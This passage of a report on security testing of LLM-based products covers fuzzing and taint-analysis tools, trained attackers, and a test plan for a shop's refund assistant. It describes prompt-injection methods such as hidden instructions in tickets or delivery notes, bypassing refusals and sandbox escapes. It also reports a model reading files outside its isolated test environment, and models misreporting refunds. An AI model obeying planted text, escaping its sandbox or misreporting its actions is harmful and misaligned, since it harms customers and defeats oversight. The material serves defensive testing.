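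Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents with web interfaces, all running on GPT-4o. It found 828 calls to dangerous functions and spent up to five minutes on each, or about 69 hours in total. Model costs were at most $6.90 per agent.

The search found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the 20 agents, and a manual review found no false positives. The paper's abstract gives the number of resulting CVE IDs as 23, but a later passage gives 27. The 34 flaws are nearly as many as the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws in Ma and colleagues' census of public records, though the two sets may overlap.

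The researchers also showed that attackers could exploit all 34 flaws with harmful commands. In 14 cases, they had to add wording to get past the model's refusals or the developer's instructions, and in five they had to escape a restricted environment. Developers often relied on telling the model to refuse dangerous requests, even where they could have added a check in the code.

LLMSmith, an earlier tool that looks for routes mainly by reading the code, found only ten of the same flaws and reported 332 false positives. It missed 16 flaws because its list of dangerous functions had just three entries. Knowing about conventional flaws can therefore help a tester greatly, even without AI-specific examples.

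### What AgentFuzz missed

Liu and colleagues also wanted to test AgentFuzz on known flaws, but could not find enough published working exploits. The shortage did not stop them from finding flaws, but it made the tool's miss rate harder to measure.

Instead, they reviewed a random sample of 83 calls that AgentFuzz had classed as safe. Outsiders could not influence 78 of these, strict checks protected another four, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among all the calls it classed as safe, but because the sample contained only one, the true number could be anywhere from one to about 50. The paper gives a detection rate of 97% (34 of 35), which counts only known flaws. If there were ten more, the rate would be about 77%.

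The missed flaw was in Devika, a coding agent. Devika stored the attacker's text after one message and passed it to the dangerous function only after a second message. AgentFuzz sends single messages, so it cannot find such flaws. It also assumes that the attacker talks to the agent directly, so it does not cover instructions planted in a document or web page.

Other researchers have applied the approach to different flaws. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, which looks for requests that make an agent use up its computing resources. AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular agents. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) targets flaws that span several tools, which testing one tool at a time could miss.

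### TaintP2X: assuming the output is hostile

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that analyzes Python code without running it and treats model output as dangerous. The tool starts with 97 sources, which are functions that return text from a model, and 236 possible sinks. Developers often wrap model calls in their own functions, so a language model reads the surrounding code and adds these wrappers to the list of sources.

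TaintP2X follows data forward from the sources and backward from the sinks, and keeps the functions that both searches reach. A language model then discards routes where the prompt is entirely fixed text, and judges whether any checks on the remaining routes make the output safe.

He and colleagues tested TaintP2X on 35 known flaws, and it found 27 (77%), including those in LangChain's math chain and in LlamaIndex's handling of SQL. AgentFuzz could not analyse 23 of the flaws, most of which were in libraries rather than complete applications. Of the 12 it could analyse, AgentFuzz found seven and TaintP2X found ten.

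The researchers then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 GitHub projects that had at least 50 stars, called a language model and contained a possible sink. This table shows what each stage added:

| Stages in use | Real flaws | False positives | Share of reports that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing from the listed functions only | 79 | 139 | 36% |
| Adding developers' own functions as sources | 95 | 168 | 36% |
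| Adding a language model's check of each route | 85 | 47 | 64% |
| Adding a check that outsiders can influence the prompt | 78 | 36 | 68% |

The two checks removed 132 of the 168 false positives, but the number of real flaws found also fell by 17. The paper lists only four real flaws as lost, which does not fit its other figures. A company that can review more reports might prefer to leave the checks out.

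The paper also counts 101 routes in 75 projects, but does not explain how this total relates to the 78 real flaws. Of these routes, 74 end in running code or commands. The researchers sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven and fixed five. The other 33 could be wrong, unimportant or unanswered.

AgentFuzz found flaws in 70% of the agents it tested, while TaintP2X reported routes in fewer than 2% of the projects it checked. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of projects, since Liu and colleagues chose well-known agents with web interfaces and He and colleagues included almost any popular program that calls a model. But TaintP2X also loses track of data when a program selects a function only at runtime, which is how agents often choose their tools.

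### What mainstream code scanners cover

Companies that sell code scanners have begun to add rules for LLM-based products. Some rules cover how input from outsiders reaches the model, and others cover how the model's output reaches a sink, an operation where untrusted data can cause harm.

GitHub's CodeQL engine concentrates on the first half. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026) announced an experimental check for prompt injection in Python in February. In July, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026) added a JavaScript and TypeScript check that warns when a user's text reaches the system prompt. This is useful because the system prompt should contain only the developer's instructions. A warning for every user message that reaches a model would flag almost any chatbot.

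According to Cupovic's undated announcement, *Snyk Code Improvements*, Snyk's scanner reports when untrusted data flows from an LLM to a sensitive function, and it does so in every language it supports.

The *October 2025 change log* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists Python rules for both prompt injection and poor handling of model output. AWS's *April 2026 change log* (2026) describes a rule for unsafe output that recognises at least ten model providers and 35 patterns of dangerous use. The October 2025 rules came about 37 months after the first public examples of prompt injection, although Snyk may have added support earlier.

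Even a long list of patterns can miss a flaw like Langroid's. AWS lists Python's `eval()` but not the pandas function, and a scanner that recognises only the providers' own functions might miss a call made through Langroid's code. Datadog uses a more flexible method. Language models read the code, and a separate step checks their findings. It covers the OWASP list of LLM risks in six programming languages.

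None of these announcements includes figures for how many real flaws the rules find or how many false positives they produce. A company could measure this by running a scanner on old versions of LangChain and Langroid, whose flaws are public.

### Attackers trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding results instead of showing it correct answers. To train an attacker, developers build a simulated product and repeat four steps:

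1. The attacking model writes several inputs for the same task, such as emails that a simulated assistant will read.
2. The simulated product processes each input and acts on it.
3. A program checks whether the attack succeeded, for example whether the assistant sent a planted secret to the wrong address.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write inputs like the successful ones and less likely to write inputs like the failures.

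Developers can train a testing tool without records of earlier flaws in the product, as long as they have a goal and a way to check whether the tool has met it. OpenAI's GPT-Red and the research tool PISmith were both trained this way. Training also produces records of failed attempts, which published reports usually leave out. A company could therefore build a private set of examples for a product that has no CVE records.

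Training has trouble starting if the attacker model almost never succeeds. Suppose the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and training compares attempts in groups of 16. About 98% of the groups would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them. Developers can begin with an easier target or give the model some known attacks to build on.

An automated attacker can also search for better inputs without any training. *AGENTVIGIL*, by Wang, Siu and colleagues, starts with a collection of good attack texts and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which divides attempts between promising options and ones it has barely explored. The tool attacks agents through content they read, which AgentFuzz does not test, and does not need access to the agents' internal workings. It needs good examples to start from, but these can be general attack texts rather than records of flaws in similar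 products.

The simulation limits what a trained attacker can find. If a practice version of Langroid's agent had returned a prepared answer instead of running the pandas calculation, no attack on it could have revealed the flaw. Differences in permissions, stored documents or the underlying model can also make an attack work in the simulation but fail on the real product, or the reverse. Testers should therefore use a private copy of the real product to repeat successful attacks.

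The attacker may also keep rewording one trick that works, as PISmith and RL-Hammer did, so a large collection of attacks may cover only a few types.

The success check has to be reliable as well. A program can easily check whether a database entry changed, and AgentFuzz's check for whether a test value reaches a dangerous function could serve as a reward. Checking whether an assistant gave subtly biased advice is much harder. Developers can use another language model as the judge, but training may then produce text that the judge wrongly counts as a successful attack.

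### Which flaws each method can reach

The table below is a judgement based on how the methods work:

| Type of flaw | Source-to-sink analysis | AgentFuzz | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output reaches a dangerous function | Yes, with false positives | Yes, if one message is enough | Yes, if the simulation includes the function |
| An attacker misuses a tool that works as designed | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if a program can check the result |
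| Evasion of a classifier | No | No | Yes |
| Model extraction or inversion | No | No | Possibly, but success is harder to check |
| Poisoned training data | No | No | Only by chance |

Scarce records matter least for flaws in the first row, because testers already know the dangerous functions. Such flaws may make up a large share of those that get CVE IDs. In Ma and colleagues' census, 27 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws involved running code or a database query that a model wrote.

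Tool misuse is harder to find from the code. A support assistant may issue a refund to the wrong person even though the refund function works correctly. Source-to-sink analysis could flag the call, but it would flag legitimate refunds too. A trained attacker can find a conversation that leads to a wrongful refund, provided the developers have written down which refunds are allowed.

Attacks on the model itself may involve no faulty code. A trained attacker suits evasion well because a program can check whether an altered malicious file still works and whether the classifier lets it through. For extraction, testers can compare the copied model's answers with the original's, but they have to decide how close a copy must be to count as theft. For inversion, they need to know the training data to tell a correct guess from an invented one.

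Model poisoning is the hardest flaw to find by testing, because a poisoned model may behave normally until it receives a particular trigger. An attacker model in training gets no reward for coming close to the trigger, so it has nothing to learn from. Promptfoo's *Building a security scanner for LLM apps* treats poisoning as out of scope for code scanning because the problem is in the model. Testers would have to examine where the model and its training data came from, and past cases of poisoning would help them know what to look for.

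## Planning a test of an LLM-based product when few examples exist

Suppose a shop wants to test its support assistant before release. The assistant reads customers' emails, searches internal documents, queries the order database and can issue refunds without human approval. Public vulnerability databases list few flaws in similar products, so the shop has to base its test plan on the assistant's design.

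### Map the sources, sinks and permissions

OWASP's *AI security testing*, a set of test procedures on the non-profit's AI Exchange website, tells testers to list every tool, data source and outside input before they attack anything. In the support assistant, text from outsiders can reach the model in three ways:

- Anyone who knows the shop's address can send an email, with or without attachments.
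- Staff write the internal documents, but the collection may also include old customer emails or pages copied from suppliers.
- Customers fill in some database fields themselves, such as their names and delivery notes.

The next step is to list what the assistant can do, what permission each action needs, and what an attack would visibly change.

| Action | Permission it needs | Permission it may have | Proof of a successful attack |
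|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | The sender's own orders, within the shop's policy | Any order | A forbidden refund in the payment records |
| Query the database | Read the sender's orders | Read and change every table | Another customer's rows in the query log, or a changed value |
| Send a reply | Write to the sender | Write to any address | A planted secret in an outgoing email |
| Show the conversation to staff | Display plain text | Display HTML | A harmless test script runs in the browser |

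Three sources and four actions make 12 paths to test. A tester who works from a list of known attacks might send hundreds of them by email and never put one in a delivery note. The map also shows some problems before anyone tries an attack. If the refund function accepts any order number, the shop should restrict it whether or not anyone can trick the model.

OWASP also asks testers to decide in advance how deeply to test each part, and to report anything they don't test as a finding.

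### Test the ordinary software first

Most recorded flaws in AI software are conventional, and testing for them takes little effort because the result is usually the same each time. In the 295 GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected, the most common of 99 weakness types were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22). For the support assistant, this means checking the program that opens email attachments, the login for the document index and the version of every library.

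In one of the two OWASP tests that bypass the model, the tester calls the refund function directly and asks for a refund on another customer's order, a refund larger than the price, or the same refund twice. If the function accepts any of these, the only protection is the system prompt, and an attacker may be able to get the model to ignore it.

In the other test, the tester searches the document index with different users' credentials. The product fails if a search returns a document that the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model would later decline to repeat the contents. The tester should also delete a document and search again, because a copy may remain in the index or a cache.

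There is some evidence that limits in ordinary code resist attacks better than instructions to a model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its prompts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

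Refunds are harder to check than leaked secrets, because a program can search for a known secret but may be unable to verify that a customer's parcel arrived broken. It can still enforce simple limits, such as one refund per order and no refunds to non-customers.

### Follow each path to an effect

The next tests check whether hostile text can trigger one of the four actions. OWASP recommends pairing each attack with an automatic check for its effect. In its example, a support ticket contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to fetch the main database password and include it in the answer. The check looks for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside.

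A test of the path from email to refund could work like this:

1. Create two test customers, A and B, each with an order that no longer qualifies for a refund.
2. Send an ordinary question from B and confirm that no refund appears. Otherwise, a refund in the later steps might be a normal mistake by the assistant.
3. Send the same question with a hidden instruction to refund A's order.
4. Have a program compare the payment records before and after.
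5. Restore the database, the inbox and anything the assistant remembers, then repeat.

The assistant's reply is poor evidence of whether it took an action. A model may write that it has issued a refund without calling the refund function, or issue a refund without mentioning it.

For the document path, OWASP advises adding the hostile text by the route an attacker would use. If the shop archives customer emails in its document collection, the tester should email the text to the shop and wait for it to be archived. The tester then checks that a realistic search returns the text before testing whether the model follows it. Otherwise, a test could pass only because the attack never reached the model.

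Emails are the easiest source to test, but planted text deserves at least as much time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated products. Attacks planted in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a wrongful refund, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The models are now old and the participants chose their own attacks, so the exact ratio may not apply to a current product.

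OWASP also recommends testing single messages and longer conversations separately, because an assistant that refuses a request in the first email may agree by the tenth. If staff must approve large refunds, testers should check whether urgent wording or a long queue of requests leads staff to approve a refund they should reject.

Every attack test needs a harmless counterpart, because otherwise the shop could pass the security test with an assistant that refuses everything. Customers with a valid claim must still get their refunds, and an email that begins "please ignore my previous message" should not trigger an alarm.

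### How many times to repeat an attack

Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, one failed attempt is weak evidence. If an attack works with probability p, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that the attempts are independent. To have a probability c of seeing at least one success, a tester needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. With c at 95%, an attack that works 5% of the time takes 59 attempts, one that works 1% of the time takes 299, and one that works 0.1% of the time takes 2,995.

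The same calculation gives an upper bound on an attack's success rate after a run of failures. If all 100 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. An attack with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of 100-attempt tests. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

A 3% success rate can still be dangerous. At that rate, an attacker who sent 25 emails would have a 53% chance of getting at least one refund, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

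Repetition soon makes a test very large. Ten attack texts on each of the 12 paths, with 299 runs per text, would take 35,880 runs. The shop could instead run each text 299 times on the three paths that end in a refund and 59 times on the other nine, for a total of 14,280 runs. OWASP warns against dismissing a severe outcome because it is rare, so a path that could expose the whole customer database may also need 299 runs per text.

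The formula works only if the runs are independent. If the product caches its answers, or its settings make the model respond almost identically each time, the tester may learn little more from 100 runs than from one. If the assistant remembers earlier emails, each failure may change the next attempt.

The formula also needs the success rate of one attack on one task, and an average over several tasks can mislead. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the center's tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. After 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. If each task had a 57% success rate, all five would almost certainly have succeeded within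 25 attempts, so at least one must have been much harder than the average. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately for this reason, and because a stolen file does more harm than an unwanted email.

According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With an independent 17.8% chance of success on each attempt, the rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth, so some test scenarios were probably far easier to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so a result for one product is weak evidence about another that uses the same model.

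### Attackers who adapt

The 3% bound applies only to the exact attack text that the tester repeated. Even 10,000 failed attempts with that text would not bound the success rate of a different one. A real attacker who fails will learn from the assistant's reply, change the wording and try again, so the success rate does not stay fixed.

In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured success on another. The shop can do the same by writing attacks against some sample emails and counting successes only on new emails. Otherwise it might measure how well an attack fits a single email.

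Low success rates for fixed attacks can therefore be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed ones. Part of that increase comes from a harder test, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40 that the researchers had chosen for being vulnerable.

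Adaptive attacks can still have a low success rate. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a defence called DRIFT on three models. Adaptive attacks at least doubled the success rate on each model, but the highest rate was only 9%.

The shop can start with attacks that have beaten strong models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed 8,648 successful attacks from a public competition. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that succeeded against weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The testers can then adapt these attacks to the assistant by hand or with an automated attacker.

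If an automated attacker finds nothing, the tool may be at fault. *RAISED* (2026) used the attack tool PISmith against its own defence. For most combinations of model and defence, the tool never succeeded, but the paper declined to count this as evidence that the defence could resist adaptive attackers. The shop can check its own tool by running it against a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant. If the tool fails there too, its failure on the real assistant is very weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

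### Brief a model to do the testing

A language model can read the assistant's code, write attacks and run many of these tests, but it needs information that was missing from its training. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. A tester who used it in early December would have to supply more than five months of advisories.

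The briefing for the support assistant should include:

- the map of sources, actions and permissions, with the system prompt and the definition of each tool;
- the exact version of every library, with its current documentation;
- recent advisories for those libraries and for similar products, found by searching the descriptions as well as the official weakness types;
- a written procedure for each path, such as the five steps for refunds;
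- the refund policy, so that the model knows which refunds are wrong.

Written procedures deserve particular care because, in tests by Dahiya and colleagues, they more than doubled the number of flaws an agent found.

An ordinary program should decide whether each attack worked. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the XBOW project, advises people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability" in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. For the refund path, the program only has to read the payment records. A person should write or review that program, because a model that writes both the attack and the check could make the same mistake in both.

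OWASP accepts a language model or a person as the judge of effects that no simple check can detect. The shop should report those results separately from results confirmed by a program.

A model can leave gaps in the test by refusing some tasks. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but warns that the model's safeguards will also block some harmless security work. The shop should record any refused test as not run and give it to another model or a person.

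The tester also needs firm limits. During external testing, Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, exploited a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The shop should run the test on a private copy with invented customers and a fake payment service, and block access to the real systems at the network level. Telling the model to stay within the test would not be enough, particularly because it will be reading hostile text.

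### OWASP, NIST and MITRE ATLAS guidance

The three bodies ask different things of a tester, and OWASP gives the most complete procedure, though it spreads it over several publications. OWASP (2025) announced a guide to attacking generative AI systems in January 2025. Version 1.0 of a broader testing guide followed in November, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. That guide has named tests for the application, model, data and infrastructure, including one for indirect prompt injection. The AI Security Verification Standard, or AISVS, is a checklist for confirming that a product has the right protections.

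On measurement, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advises adapting attacks to the product, repeating them and reporting results for each harmful task separately. It has also released its additions to AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents. But NIST was still collecting material for formal guidance in January 2026, when it asked the public for examples, methods and recommendations on agent security (Federal Register, 2026).

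MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems, with case studies and countermeasures. It is more useful for finding gaps in a test plan than for deciding how to run the test. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques added in September 2025, including stealing data through an agent's tools and collecting passwords through document retrieval, both of which could happen to the support assistant. ATLAS also rates each technique's maturity by whether it has been shown to work in research, demonstrated on a realistic system, or used in a real incident. A shop with little time could start with the techniques used in real incidents, but a new product may face attacks that nobody has used yet.

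| Guidance | Main use for a tester | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | Step-by-step procedures | Web page that editors can revise at any time |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Named tests to work through | Version 1.0 in November 2025 |
| AISVS | Checklist of protections | Version 1.0 locked, 1.01 in progress |
| CAISI | Measuring and reporting success rates | Article from January 2025, updated that December |
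| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques and real cases | Monthly by May 2026 |

ATLAS used to change more slowly. Its update page lists 18 months with releases between June 2021 and October 2025, roughly one every three months, with a seven-month gap in 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced the monthly schedule, more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and a faster process for reporting on major incidents. In February 2026, for example, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) analyzed incidents involving the agent OpenClaw and the techniques attackers used.

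The MITRE project has also begun to write playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. These could save the shop some work, but it would still have to adapt them to its refund function. Attackers may exploit a newly published flaw within a day, so even a monthly catalogue is too slow for such flaws, and the shop should check advisories for its libraries much more often.

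### Retest after each change

OWASP recommends rerunning the tests regularly, and at least before each deployment, with the model version, prompts, tools and permissions that customers will use. The support assistant can fail in new ways when any of these changes or when the shop adds a new source of documents.

The shop doesn't have to run all 14,280 attacks every time. Whenever its code changes, it can replay fixed malicious outputs, as Ma and colleagues did. For example, it can feed in a request to refund a stranger's order and check that the program rejects it. It needs to run the slower tests with a live model after a change to the model, the system prompt or the tools. If an outside company hosts the model and may update it without notice, the shop should also run a small set of these tests every week.

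A newer model may not be safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked all 13 models tested and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack. CAISI hijacked the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% of the time, although it resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor. A team that reran only its old attacks after such an upgrade would see an improvement and miss the model's weakness to other attacks.

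Testing a repair takes as many runs as the original test. If an attack works 1% of the time and the repair does nothing, the attack still has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Over 299 runs, that chance falls to 5%. A repair in ordinary code is easier to confirm, because the tester can call the refund function directly and see whether it rejects the order.

To choose tests for repairs, Ma and colleagues kept a variation of an attack only if it worked on the vulnerable version and the official repair stopped it. They kept a test of normal features only if both the vulnerable and repaired versions passed it. The shop can build its own collection of tests this way each time it fixes a flaw.

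### What a clean report can claim

A report that calls the assistant "secure against prompt injection" claims more than any of these tests can show. A report on the path from email to refund might instead read:

> Between 1 and 5 December, we tried ten attack texts on the email path, 299 times each, using the model, prompt and permissions listed below. None caused a forbidden refund. For each text, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%. An automated attacker also failed in all 2,000 attempts, although it succeeded against a weakened copy. We did not test attachments or conversations of more than five emails.

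The 1% bound applies separately to each of the ten texts. It does not apply to the 2,000 automated attempts, which have no bound because the attacker kept changing its text. The report should also give the number of valid refunds that the assistant wrongly refused. If direct calls and a code review both confirm it, the strongest claim the report could make is that the refund function rejects any order that does not belong to the sender. That claim would still hold if an attacker found a better prompt, though the attacker might then get a forbidden refund on their own order.

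### Record findings for other testers

Suppose the test does find a flaw, in which a delivery note makes the assistant refund another customer's order. Ma and colleagues recommend that benchmarks of LLM flaws state whether the model takes part in the exploit and how its output reaches the sensitive operation. A useful record of the shop's flaw would contain this and more:

| Field | Example entry |
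|---|---|
| Where the text entered | Delivery note, written by a customer |
| Route | Database result, then model, then refund function |
| Was the model necessary? | Yes, because customers cannot call the function themselves |
| Configuration | Model version, system prompt, tools and test dates |
| Input | The full text, including any hidden formatting |
| Result | Forbidden refund in 12 of 300 runs |
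| Failed attempts | 14 other wordings, none successful in 59 runs each |
| Excess permission | The function could refund any order |
| Repair | The function now checks who owns the order; valid refunds still work |

The failed attempts are worth including because published reports usually omit them. The shop should remove customers' data and passwords, and repair the flaw before publishing the details.

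The right place to record a flaw depends on its cause. If the flaw is in an open-source library, the shop should report it to the developers and ask for a CVE ID. A flaw in the shop's own hosted code is less likely to get one. The shop can also submit a technique or case study to MITRE ATLAS, which accepts them from outsiders and included a user-submitted case in its September 2025 release.
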